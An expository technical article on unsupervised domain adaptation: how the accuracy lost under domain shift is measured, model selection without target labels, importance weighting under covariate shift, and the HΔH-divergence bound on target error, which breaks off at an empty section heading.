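# Unsupervised Representation Learning under Domain Shift

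## The setting and how the loss of accuracy is measured

Domain shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data to which people later apply it. It usually makes the model less accurate. Labelling new data for each use would recover most of the lost accuracy, but labels cost money and take up experts' time, while unlabelled text and images are nearly free. Unsupervised representation learning uses a large unlabelled collection to learn how to turn each raw input into a vector of numbers. Researchers then train a classifier on those vectors with whatever labels exist. Since the 2000s, they have hoped that such classifiers would lose less accuracy under domain shift, but theoretical and experimental results have not always agreed on whether to expect this.

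The standard example is sentiment classification. A shop trains a classifier on thousands of star-rated book reviews to tell praise from complaint, then runs it on reviews of kitchen appliances. Customers might praise a novel as "thrilling" but a saucepan as "sturdy". If "sturdy" rarely occurs in the book reviews, training leaves the weight on that word near zero, and the classifier ignores some of the best evidence in the kitchen reviews. *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) uses the same two adjectives to contrast appliances with DVDs. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2012) compares books with appliances and gives the example "energy efficient", which never appears in book reviews. The phrase does appear next to "good" and "love" in kitchen reviews, and a procedure can learn that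 association without labels.

### Domains, features and labels

The source domain is the distribution that supplies the labelled training data, here book reviews. The target domain is the distribution in which people use the model, here kitchen reviews. Definitions of "domain" differ a little. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, define it as a space of possible inputs with a probability distribution P(X) over them. They put the labels into a separate object, the task, with its own P(Y|X). Source and target then share a task but differ in P(X), which is called covariate shift. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain by the joint distribution P(X,Y), so the same words can mean different things in the source and target. Ramponi and Plank point out that people who work on language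 mostly use the term more loosely, for a corpus with a common topic, style or genre, and that nobody has settled whether Twitter is one domain or many.

A representation, or set of features, is the vector φ(x) that a classifier h receives in place of the original input x, so the prediction is h(φ(x)). The raw representation of a review is a list of zeros and ones marking which of the 5,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases it contains. A learned representation replaces that list. Glorot and colleagues fit their feature learner on unlabelled reviews from every available domain, then train a linear classifier on the transformed source reviews and apply it, unchanged, to the target.

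This is unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a project has labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled examples from the target. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target, since the source labels are required. A project with a small number of labelled kitchen reviews is doing supervised domain adaptation, or semi-supervised adaptation if it also uses unlabelled ones. A project with no kitchen reviews at all faces out-of-distribution generalization, which Ramponi and Plank call the most challenging of these set-ups, because the model has to cope with targets that nobody specified in advance.

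*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) also describes two versions of unsupervised adaptation with more restricted access to the data. In source-free adaptation, the source data are no longer available when the target data arrive, and only the trained source model remains. In test-time adaptation, target examples arrive in small batches, and the model has to adjust to each batch before labelling it.

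### The error measures

The transfer error e(S,T) is the error rate on the target domain T of a model trained on labels from the source domain S. The in-domain errors, e(S,S) and e(T,T), are the error rates when the training and test data come from the same domain.

Glorot and colleagues compare every method with one fixed baseline, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that adds up weighted features) trained on raw features with target labels. Its in-domain error is e_b(T,T), and the transfer loss is

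t(S,T) = e(S,T) − e_b(T,T).

With many domains of very different difficulty, differences average badly. Suppose the baseline makes 4% errors on one target and 20% on another, and a method adds 2 points to each. The transfer loss is 2 both times, although in the easy domain the errors have grown by half and in the hard one by a tenth. Chen and colleagues also worried that a few difficult pairs would dominate the mean. Both groups therefore report the transfer ratio, averaged over all n ordered pairs with S ≠ T:

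Q = (1/n) Σ e(S,T) / e_b(T,T).

A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model does as well as the baseline with target labels. When the baseline error is tiny, the ratio can be large even if the error rises by only a few percentage points. For example, an increase from 1% to 3% gives a ratio of 3. Feature learning also changes performance within each domain, so Glorot and colleagues add an in-domain ratio, the average of e(T,T)/e_b(T,T) over the m domains.

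### What "reducing the loss" can mean

People who claim that a method reduces the loss from domain shift may have any of these in mind:

- The target error e(S,T) goes down.
- The source drop, e(S,T) − e(S,S), goes down. This is the fall in quality that a developer notices on moving the model from the domain where it was tested to the one where it is used.
- The target drop, e(S,T) − e(T,T), goes down. This is the distance from a model with the same features and the same training procedure that had target labels.

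The names of the two drops come from Calderon and colleagues, who define them on scores instead of errors, which only flips the signs. The two are tied together by an identity:

source drop = target drop + [e(T,T) − e(S,S)].

The bracketed term compares the difficulty of the two domains and does not measure transfer. In their thought experiment, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. The drop is 15 points in both cases, but the model transfers better to C. A model trained on B scores only 80 on B, so 10 of the 15 points lost there come from B being harder than A. A model trained on C scores 70 on C, 5 points below the model trained on A.

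Calderon and colleagues then measured both drops over more than 14,000 shifts, with 21 models and seven language tasks. For models fine-tuned on source labels, both drops were positive in more than half the cases in most tasks, so the ordinary picture of domain shift is usually right. The effect of difficulty on the source drop varies a lot between tasks. In question generation, the difference in difficulty accounted for 96% of the variation in the source drop and 2% of the variation in the target drop; in sentiment analysis, it accounted for 34% and 8%. Part of this relationship follows arithmetically from the identity above. The average source drop equals the average target drop whenever every domain is used in turn as source and as target, so the distinction matters most for individual pairs of domains and for test sets chosen for their difficulty.

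Despite its name, the transfer loss belongs with the first meaning. For a given target, e_b(T,T) is the same for every method compared, so ranking methods on one pair of domains by transfer loss gives the same order as ranking them by target error.

### An invented example

This table gives made-up error rates, in percent, for one source and one target. It compares the raw features, which are the baseline, with two imaginary sets of learned features.

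| | Raw features | Learned features A | Learned features B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error, source labels: e(S,S) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Transfer error: e(S,T) | 24 | 17 | 20 |
| Target error, target labels: e(T,T) | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Source drop | 14 | 9 | 18 |
| Target drop | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Transfer loss | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| Transfer ratio | 1.33 | 0.94 | 1.11 |

Features A improve everything. How much they improve depends on the column of arithmetic one believes. The transfer loss goes from 6 to −1, which reads as though the problem had been solved with a point to spare. The target drop goes from 6 to 3, which says that half of the problem is still there. Both are correct, and the difference lies in what the transferred model is up against. The transfer loss sets it against the old target-trained model, at 18. The target drop sets it against a target-trained model that also has the new features,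 at 14. In symbols,

transfer loss = target drop + [e(T,T) − e_b(T,T)],

and for features A that is 3 + (14 − 18) = −1. The four points in the bracket are a general gain from better features, which anyone with target labels would have enjoyed too.

Features B cut the target error from 24 to 20, so the shop should prefer them to the raw features. Yet both drops grow, the source drop from 14 to 18 and the target drop from 6 to 9, because B helps more when the training labels come from the test domain than when they come from another domain. Judged by either drop, B looks worse than the raw features. A milder version of this happens in practice. Calderon and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data raised scores both in-domain and across domains, but in text-generation tasks the drop between the two grew somewhat. They attribute this to stronger anchoring to the source.

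The drops can also make a poor classifier look good. A classifier that labels every review positive is wrong half the time on any domain with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, yet its source drop and target drop are both zero. Neither drop is much use without the target error.

### Negative transfer loss

In the Amazon product-review experiments, Glorot and colleagues found a negative transfer loss for each of the four target domains and attributed these losses to the quality of their features. Chen and colleagues found several and went further, calling them a strong indication that the new representation "bridges the gap between domains".

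As the example shows, the transfer loss can be negative while the target drop is well above zero. Showing that the gap has closed requires e(T,T) for the new features, which the transfer loss does not include. A negative transfer loss does show that, for that pair of domains, unlabelled data and source labels gave better results than the baseline did with target labels, so anyone satisfied with the baseline classifier could have skipped labelling the target data.

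Even a target drop of zero or less needs careful interpretation, because the target-trained reference can itself be poor. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers adapted between medical image collections with reference models trained on labelled target data. The best adapted model beat the reference on four of eleven transfers, including one between two sets of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where it reached 93.2% accuracy against the reference's 90.9%. Xiong and colleagues had not tuned the reference models much. They suggest that these models suffered from imbalanced classes in some targets and from having fewer labels than the adapted models, which could also use the source labels. The scans still came from different cohorts, but when target labels are scarce, a large labelled source may produce a better model even if it matches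 the target imperfectly.

### Choosing settings without target labels

All of these measures apply to a finished model, and finishing one requires choosing settings such as how much of the input to corrupt during feature learning, how many layers to stack and when to stop training. Glorot and colleagues list candidate values for five settings, which give 2,100 possible combinations. In ordinary supervised learning, the developer holds back some labelled data, scores each candidate on it and keeps the best. Doing the same in unsupervised domain adaptation would require labelled target data, which the developer does not have.

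The simplest substitute for target accuracy is accuracy on held-out source data. Chen and colleagues chose their method's two hyperparameters by five-fold cross-validation on the source labels. Glorot and colleagues used the average in-domain validation error. If they averaged over all the domains, as their wording suggests, they used labels from domains that were targets elsewhere in the experiment, though they never used transfer error itself. Source accuracy helps identify bad models but is a poor way to rank decent ones. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) found that low source accuracy went with low target accuracy, but high source accuracy did not guarantee high target accuracy.

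Several more elaborate criteria exist:

- Deep embedded validation, from You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, computes the loss on each held-back source example and weights it by how probable it is that the example belongs to the target, according to a classifier that separates the domains. Book reviews that resemble kitchen reviews count for more. The score can explode when the weights hardly vary.
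- Reverse validation adapts from source to target, uses the resulting model to guess labels for the target data, and then adapts back from the target with its guessed labels to the source. The score is the accuracy of this second model on the true source labels. It doubles the training time.
- Information maximization needs only the target predictions. If p_i is the vector of class probabilities for target example i and H is entropy, the score is H(average of the p_i) − average of the H(p_i). It is high when each prediction is confident and the predictions together spread over all classes.
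- Soft neighborhood density, from Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, rewards features that place target examples in dense clusters. A model that collapses everything into one cluster scores very well and is useless.

Another option is to use a third labelled domain only for selection. The organizers of the VisDA challenge, a competition in adapting from synthetic to real images, released one. Ericsson and colleagues call this approach fair but point out that a third labelled domain may not exist, and that its best settings may not be the best for the target.

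A researcher can also cheat by choosing the settings with the lowest target error and reporting that error. This is possible because benchmark data sets include target labels for computing the final score. The literature calls this way of choosing settings the oracle. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) says that the resulting figure can be treated as an upper bound on what a method could do. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) calls the practice a violation of the field's main assumption.

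Oracle selection makes a method look better than it would in practice. If the 17% error of features A was the best of twenty settings with target errors from 17% to 23%, a developer without target labels might have chosen a setting with 20% error. The transfer loss would then have been 2 points, and features A would no longer have beaten the target-trained baseline. The raw-feature baseline has almost nothing to tune and stays at 24% either way, so oracle selection favors methods with more hyperparameters. Part of the gain is also luck, because the lowest of many noisy error rates on a finite test set tends to be below the true error of the model that produced it.

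Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Of the 35 with published code, 30 selected models using the full set of target labels. Six papers claimed to use reverse validation, deep embedded validation or a related reweighting method, but the code for five of them used target labels. Weak baselines also exaggerated the gains of newer methods. Papers from 2021 reported leads of up to 15.7 points over DANN, an older adaptation method, on one common image benchmark, but when Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same search, the largest lead was 5.6 points. Selecting models without target labels then lowered accuracy by more than most of the remaining differences between methods. In a transfer from handwritten digits to a modified version of them, information maximization selected a model with 54.1% accuracy, while the best model in the pool had 95.2%.

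Later work has found smaller but persistent gaps. Over 21 transfers, Ericsson and colleagues got 69.9% average accuracy with oracle selection and 66.3% with the best of 15 label-free criteria, which scores how well the target features cluster. Unadapted source models reached 65.6% when selected by the oracle and 63.5% when selected by source accuracy. Adaptation therefore added a little over 4 points with oracle selection and a little under 3 with selection that used no target labels. Soft neighborhood density, which Saito and colleagues had presented as more effective than its competitors, averaged 34.5%, compared with 65.6% for source accuracy.

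In the medical study, Xiong and colleagues tested 13 criteria on ten algorithms, and the best criterion for each transfer still fell 6.4 points short of the oracle on average, and 10.6 at worst. The gap is probably larger in practice, because they needed target labels to identify the best criterion. But their oracle picks the model that scores highest on the same images used to report accuracy, about 100 scans in the brain data, so some of the gap must be due to chance.

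They also tried using a few target labels for selection. With 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the validation images in the other collections, selection reached 79.5% on average, against 78.2% for the best label-free criterion and 84.5% for the oracle. With only five scans, or 1%, it reached 74.8%. Musgrave and colleagues had already objected that anyone who has target labels should also train on them, which makes the problem semi-supervised.

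## Covariate shift and reweighting

A classifier can lose accuracy in a new domain because the inputs change, because the class proportions change, or because the same input now has a different label. Each change needs a different correction, and we cannot always tell from unlabelled target data which one occurred. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probability (or density) of an input x, such as a review, in the source and target domains, and let y be its label.

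### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the input (covariate) distributions p_S(x) and p_T(x) differ, but p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, is the same in both domains. The word "sturdy" roughly fits this pattern, since it is rare in book reviews and common in kitchen reviews but is praise in both.

Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a shop trains a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative book reviews, then runs it on all incoming book reviews, 90% of which are positive. In both the training data and the incoming reviews, the word "fine" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones. A review containing "fine" is positive with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.4 in the training data and 0.18/(0.18 + 0.03) = 0.86 among the incoming reviews, so the best guess based on that word changes from negative to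 positive.

*Learning under Target Shift* (2026), whose title uses the other common name for label shift, corrects for this by weighting each label by the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency. It estimates the ratio from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In the example, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for positive training reviews and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for negative ones. The shop can work out the 90% without labelling the incoming reviews. If "fine" appears in 21% of them and q is the share that are positive, then 0.2q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.21, which gives q = 0.9.

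The labelling rule can also change between domains, which Feng and Tian (2024) call posterior drift in *Lecture 2*, part of a short course on transfer learning. For example, "It put me to sleep within ten minutes" is a complaint in a thriller review but praise in a pillow review. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the "fine" example shows, but only through the class proportions, so the change can be calculated from them. Posterior drift has no such formula. Reweighting the thriller reviews does not help either, because the ones that contain this sentence have the wrong label for pillows.

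Covariate shift allows any change in p(x), so unlabelled data can never refute it. In the "fine" example, the shop sees the word's frequency fall from 25% to 21%. It keeps the probability of 0.4 if it assumes covariate shift and moves to 0.86 if it assumes label shift. Only target labels can show which assumption is right. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) drop the assumption that the labelling rule stays fixed. They assume only that some single classifier does well in both domains, and they compare the input distributions with the HΔH-divergence, which researchers can estimate from unlabelled samples.

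### When covariate shift costs accuracy

Covariate shift need not permanently increase target error. The prediction with the lowest expected loss at each x depends only on p(y|x), which is the same in both domains. If the model class contains the rule that makes this prediction at every x, that rule minimizes both source and target error. Ordinary training then converges to it, given enough source data covering the target's inputs.

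A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the true rule. Even its best member is wrong for some inputs, and which ones depends on where the training data are dense. For example, suppose the true rule is y = x² without noise, the model is a straight line, the source is uniform on [0, 2], and the target is uniform on [1, 2].

On an interval with midpoint c and half-width h, write x = c + u, so that x² = c² + 2cu + u². A line can match the first two terms exactly. The best it can do with u² is to replace it by its average, h²/3, and the mean squared error is the variance of u², which is h⁴/5 − h⁴/9 = 4h⁴/45. The source has c = 1 and h = 1, which gives the line 2x − 2/3. The target has c = 1.5 and h = 0.5, which gives 3x − 13/6. These are the errors with unlimited data:

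| Model | Error on the source | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to the source: 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Best line for the target: 3x − 13/6 | 0.672 | 0.0056 |
| Quadratic fitted to the source: x² | 0 | 0 |

The source-trained line has sixteen times the target error of the best line. Its source drop is still zero, because its errors on the upper half of [0, 2] mirror those on the lower half, so a developer who compared its error before and after the move would notice nothing. Held-out source data would not help in choosing between the lines either, because the line that does better on the target does much worse on the source.

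The quadratic needs no correction, which agrees with the asymptotic theory for models that contain the truth. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, present a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) for maximum-likelihood training, in which the excess target loss shrinks in proportion to

trace(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of source labels and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply data from each domain pin down the model's parameters. For linear regression on 0/1 word features, ignoring correlations between words, each word contributes its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. If "sturdy" occurs in one kitchen review in 20 and one book review in 1,000, it contributes 50, whereas a word that is equally common in both contributes 1. The loss still vanishes as n grows, but for such words it takes many more labels.

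### Importance weighting

When the model is too simple, the obvious repair is to make the training data count as if they came from the target. The target loss of a predictor h is an average over target inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns it into an average over source inputs:

Under covariate shift, the source distribution S and the target distribution T have the same p(y|x) but different p(x). If p_S(x) > 0 wherever p_T(x) > 0, the expected loss of a predictor h on the target equals a weighted expected loss on the source:

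E_T[loss(h(x), y)]
= Σ p_T(x) p(y|x) loss(h(x), y)
= Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · p(y|x) loss(h(x), y)
= E_S[w(x) loss(h(x), y)], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

The second line uses covariate shift, since it requires p(y|x) to be the same in both domains. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each source example by w(x), and training then proceeds as usual. In the straight-line example, the source density is 1/2 on [0, 2] and the target density is 1 on [1, 2], so w is 2 on [1, 2] and 0 below 1. Weighted least squares therefore ignores every point below 1, which is half the data, and fits the line 3x − 13/6.

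Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this ratio is asymptotically the best weight when the model is misspecified, and that equal weights are best when the model is correct. With noisy data, a quadratic fitted with these weights would be worse than one fitted without them, because the weights discard the points below 1, which carry information about the same curve. For samples of moderate size, which fall between the two cases, Shimodaira chose the weights by minimizing an estimate of the expected loss.

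Even flexible modern models can need weights. Much of the evidence that they don't comes from theory that assumes the model class contains the true function, as Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) point out in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*. They analyse kernel ridge regression, a form of regularized least squares that covers straight lines as well as very flexible curves. The fitted function converges to the best approximation for the source inputs without weights, and to the best approximation for the target inputs with the right weights. These approximations are the same when the class contains the true function, but even a flexible class may not contain it, for example when every function in the class is smooth and the true function has jumps.

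Gogolashvili and colleagues also discuss neural networks, for which the findings are mixed. Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained deep classifiers with weights and found that the weights had an effect only early in training, which faded once the network had separated the positive and negative examples. Their weights depended on the class, though, so the experiment is closer to label shift than to a test of weighting by p_T(x)/p_S(x). Later theory explained their observation but also derived a generalization bound that favours weighting. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that a larger network comes closer to containing the true function, which leaves less for the weights to correct. That seems right for inputs that the source covers.

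### Estimating the weights

The densities p_S and p_T are unknown for product reviews, so the weights have to be estimated from data. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) estimate the ratio of the densities directly in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They say that estimating each density and then dividing tends to perform poorly because density estimation is hard. Feng and Tian add that dividing by an estimated density can inflate errors in the numerator, and that two rough densities may have a smooth ratio.

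A classifier that tells the domains apart gives the ratio without either density. Mix n_S source inputs with n_T target inputs, and let d(x) be the probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = (n_T/n_S) · p_T(x)/p_S(x),

and therefore

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

With equal numbers of source and target samples in the straight-line example, two thirds of the points in any stretch of [1, 2] come from the target, so d = 2/3 and w = 2. Below 1, d = 0 and w = 0. Deep embedded validation, the label-free selection criterion that weights held-out source examples, uses the same calculation.

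The weights become unreliable when d(x) is close to 1. With equal sample sizes, d = 0.98 gives a weight of 49, d = 0.99 gives 99 and d = 0.995 gives 199. Few classifiers estimate probabilities accurately enough to distinguish these three values, yet the weights differ by up to a factor of four. Kernel mean matching avoids the division by searching for weights that make the weighted average of the source features match the average of the target features, with a cap on the size of each weight.

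General-purpose estimators all do worse in high dimensions. Feng and Tian bound the error of one that counts the source and target points in a small ball around x. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is now the size of the smaller sample, d is the number of input dimensions and β ≤ 1 is the smoothness of the ratio. With β = 1, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and about 4 million times as much in 20 dimensions, and bag-of-words reviews have 5,000.

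### When a few examples carry most of the weight

Even perfectly known weights can make a poor estimate. If n independent values have the same variance σ², their weighted mean has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)². A plain mean of m values has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the straight-line example, half the points have weight 2 and half have weight 0, so n_eff = n/2. Suppose that, of 1,000 labelled book reviews, 990 have weight 0.5 and ten have weight 50.5. The weights still average 1, but the effective sample size is 1,000²/25,750, or about 39, and the ten heavy reviews account for just over half the total weight. If one of those ten has the wrong star rating, the weighted error rate changes by about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 without weights.

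The weights become more uneven with every dimension in which the domains differ. Suppose the inputs have 20 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the target mean of each is half a standard deviation above the source mean. The average of w² over the source is then e^0.25 for one coordinate and e^5, or about 148, for all 20. If the weights average about 1, the effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the average of w². With 10,000 labels, it is about 7,800 if only one coordinate shifts and 67 if all 20 do.

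If the label depends on just one of 20 input coordinates, the other 19 only add noise to the weights. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) identify this as one of two statistical problems with weighting raw inputs; the other is the difficulty of estimating the density ratio. Shift in the irrelevant coordinates can increase the variance of the weighted loss even when the ratio is known, so the reweighted classifier can perform worse on the target than the unweighted one.

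A common fix is to clip the weights at a maximum. Cutting the weights of the ten heavy reviews from 50.5 to 5 would raise the effective sample size from 39 to about 600. It would also reduce their share of the total weight from 51% to 9%, which moves the fit back toward the source. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen threshold can give faster convergence than the true weights. Choosing that threshold without target labels is another model-selection problem.

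Even in the normal-distribution example, which is about as mild as a shift can be, the density ratio has no upper bound. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly, and develops estimates for unbounded ratios that are not known exactly.

### The overlap condition

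The derivation of importance weighting divides by p_S(x), so it requires p_S(x) > 0 wherever p_T(x) > 0, which is called the overlap condition. Where this condition fails, the ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) is infinite, a case that Feng and Tian call "not fixable in general".

Reweighting cannot help a model learn the effect of "energy efficient", Chen and colleagues' example of a phrase from kitchen reviews. It only multiplies the loss on existing source examples, and no book review contains the phrase. A richer model does not help either, because the phrase's 0/1 feature is zero in every source review, so every value of its coefficient fits the source labels equally well. If the source in the earlier example had covered only [1, 2], the quadratic could still have been extended down to 0, because the same three coefficients determine the whole curve. In the review model, the coefficients of other words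 do not determine the phrase's coefficient.

If 30% of kitchen reviews contain something that book reviews never contain, the weighted source error covers only the other 70%. If the weighted error is 5%, the target error could then be between 5% and 35%.

Almost any phrase has some tiny probability of appearing in a book review, so overlap may technically hold, but reweighting can still fail on a finite sample. Suppose "energy efficient" occurs in one book review in a million and one kitchen review in a hundred. Based on that feature alone, the correct weight for a book review containing the phrase is 10,000. A sample of 2,000 book reviews has a 0.2% chance of including one. The phrase therefore usually has no effect on the estimate, but in about one sample in 500, a single review outweighs all the others combined.

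This problem is worse for whole reviews than for single phrases. Words such as "novel" and "saucepan" let a classifier separate the two product categories almost perfectly, so it gives d(x) ≈ 0 to nearly every book review. The weights then depend on ratios of probabilities such as 0.001 and 0.002, and these ratios mostly reflect noise. Images have the same problem, because a computer-generated picture differs from a photograph in texture and sensor noise throughout, whatever object it shows.

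In a short history of the field, the 2026 paper *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* describes telescoping estimation, a method for estimating density ratios when the source and target domains are too far apart for a single step. The method places intermediate distributions between source and target, estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results. This can make the estimated ratio more accurate, but the true weights remain just as uneven and the effective sample size just as small.

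### Weighting in a learned feature space

Reweighting cannot make up for inputs missing from the source, but a feature map φ can represent different inputs similarly. For example, φ might map a kitchen review containing "energy efficient" and a book review containing "well written" to nearby vectors, because both phrases appear in positive reviews. The source then has examples near the target reviews in feature space, and the ratio of target to source density can be finite for the features even though it is not for the raw text.

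Jiao and colleagues analyse a three-stage version of this idea. They train a feature map φ on source labels, use a domain classifier to estimate the density ratio between the domains in the feature space, and fit a predictor weighted by that ratio. Their theory relies on sufficient features, meaning that x provides no further information about y once φ(x) is known. They also allow for a fitted map that is not sufficient, because discarding information can make p(y|φ(x)) differ between the domains even when p(y|x) does not.

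The weight of a feature vector u is the average of the raw weights of all source inputs that φ maps to u. Averaging can lower the mean of w² but cannot raise it, so the effective sample size, n divided by that mean, can increase but never decreases. In the 20-coordinate example, a φ that keeps only the relevant coordinate brings the effective sample size from 67 back to about 7,800. Estimation also becomes easier, since the exponent in Jiao and colleagues' bounds for neural networks then depends on the number of feature dimensions instead of the number of raw dimensions.

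In their experiments on six synthetic and real data sets, the full method had the highest mean accuracy of four controlled variants. This is decent evidence that feature learning and weighting work better together. It does not extend to the "energy efficient" case, because the theory still assumes that the source covers the target in the raw input space, with bounded ratios. Training φ on source labels could not provide the missing link anyway, since the phrase never appears in the labelled source reviews, though it does appear in unlabelled kitchen reviews.

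## The bound on target error

Importance weighting fails when the source contains nothing like the target inputs. A separate line of theory bounds the target error of a given classifier. This bound depends on the classifier's source error, how much the two input distributions differ, and whether any single classifier does well on both domains. The bound requires neither overlap nor covariate shift.

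Let H be a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on word features, and let h be a classifier in H. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates on the source and the target. If h is trained on source labels, ε_T(h) is the transfer error. Let ε_S(h, h′) be the share of source inputs that two classifiers h and h′ label differently, and let ε_T(h, h′) be the corresponding share of target inputs.

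### The L1 distance and its defects

The simplest way to compare two distributions is to look for the set of inputs B whose probability differs most between them. Doubling that difference gives the L1 distance:

d₁(S,T) = 2 · sup_B |Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B]|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues used it in a preliminary bound, where f_S and f_T are the labelling rules of the two domains:

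ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S,T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}.

The last term measures how often the labelling rules differ, and it is zero under covariate shift. In that case, the bound holds because the set of inputs that h gets wrong has probability ε_S(h) in the source, and moving to the target can raise the probability of any set by at most half of d₁.

This bound has two defects. The first is that we cannot estimate d₁ from samples of arbitrary distributions. If we draw two samples of 5,000 book reviews from the same shop, hardly any review will appear in both. The set B of reviews in one sample then has probability 1 in that sample and about 0 in the other, so the measured distance is close to 2, although the true distance is 0.

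d₁ is also too strict, because it counts differences that no classifier in H can use. Suppose the source is uniform over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose sixth decimal digit is even, and the target is uniform over those whose sixth digit is odd. The two never overlap, so d₁ is 2, but a classifier with a single threshold has practically the same error rate on both.

### Divergences that depend on the classifiers

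Both defects shrink if B ranges only over sets that matter to the classifiers in H. The H-divergence allows only the sets on which some classifier in H outputs 1:

d_H(S,T) = 2 · sup_{h∈H} |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|.

In the decimal-digit example, with thresholds as H, the divergence is about 0.000004. It can be estimated from samples when H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on n features has VC dimension n + 1. Picking out arbitrary sets of reviews inflated the L1 distance, but a class with finite VC dimension cannot do this in a large sample.

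The H-divergence still compares the domains on the wrong sets, though. Suppose half of the source lies at the point 1 and half at 3, and the whole target lies at 2. The true label is 1 above 2.5 and 0 below it in both domains, and h outputs 1 above 1.5 and 0 below it. Then h makes no mistakes on the source but is always wrong on the target. The threshold that best separates the domains puts half the source and all of the target on one side, so the H-divergence is 1. Adding half of it to the source error would give a bound of 50% on the target error.

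What matters is the set on which h disagrees with a good classifier, here the interval between 1.5 and 2.5. The HΔH-divergence covers such sets by taking the supremum over pairs:

d_HΔH(S,T) = 2 · sup_{h,h′∈H} |ε_S(h,h′) − ε_T(h,h′)|.

The divergence d_HΔH is 2 in this example because the two thresholds never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target. The definition also implies that, for any h and h′ in H, the disagreement rates ε_S(h,h′) and ε_T(h,h′) differ by at most ½ d_HΔH, which we will use in the proof.

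Neither divergence involves labels, so the theory accounts for posterior drift separately, through the ideal joint error,

λ = min_{h∈H} [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)],

and h* denotes the classifier that attains the minimum. By definition, the two errors of any classifier in H add up to at least λ. If λ is 40%, a classifier with 5% source error must therefore have at least 35% target error.

### The theorem and its proof

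For every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ.

The proof uses a triangle inequality for labels. If two binary classifiers disagree on an input, a third must disagree with one of them there, so the disagreement between any two is at most the sum of their disagreements with the third. A domain's labelling rule can be one of these classifiers.

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*). This is the triangle inequality on the target, between h, h* and the target labels.
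2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH. Both classifiers belong to H, so their disagreement rate changes by no more than this between the domains.
3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). This is the triangle inequality on the source, with the source labels in the middle.
4. Substituting gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

The bound also holds with the source and target domains swapped, so ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) differ by at most ½ d_HΔH + λ. The two errors can still be close when the divergence is large, because the theorem only limits their difference.

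In practice the divergence has to come from samples. With m unlabelled examples from each domain and VC dimension d, Ben-David and colleagues add a sampling term, and the result holds for all h at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4 √[(2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The theorem first appeared in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), with d_H in place of ½ d_HΔH. The proof treated the set where h and h* disagree as the positive region of a classifier in H, which is not true in general. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) corrected this.

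### The bound for a learned representation

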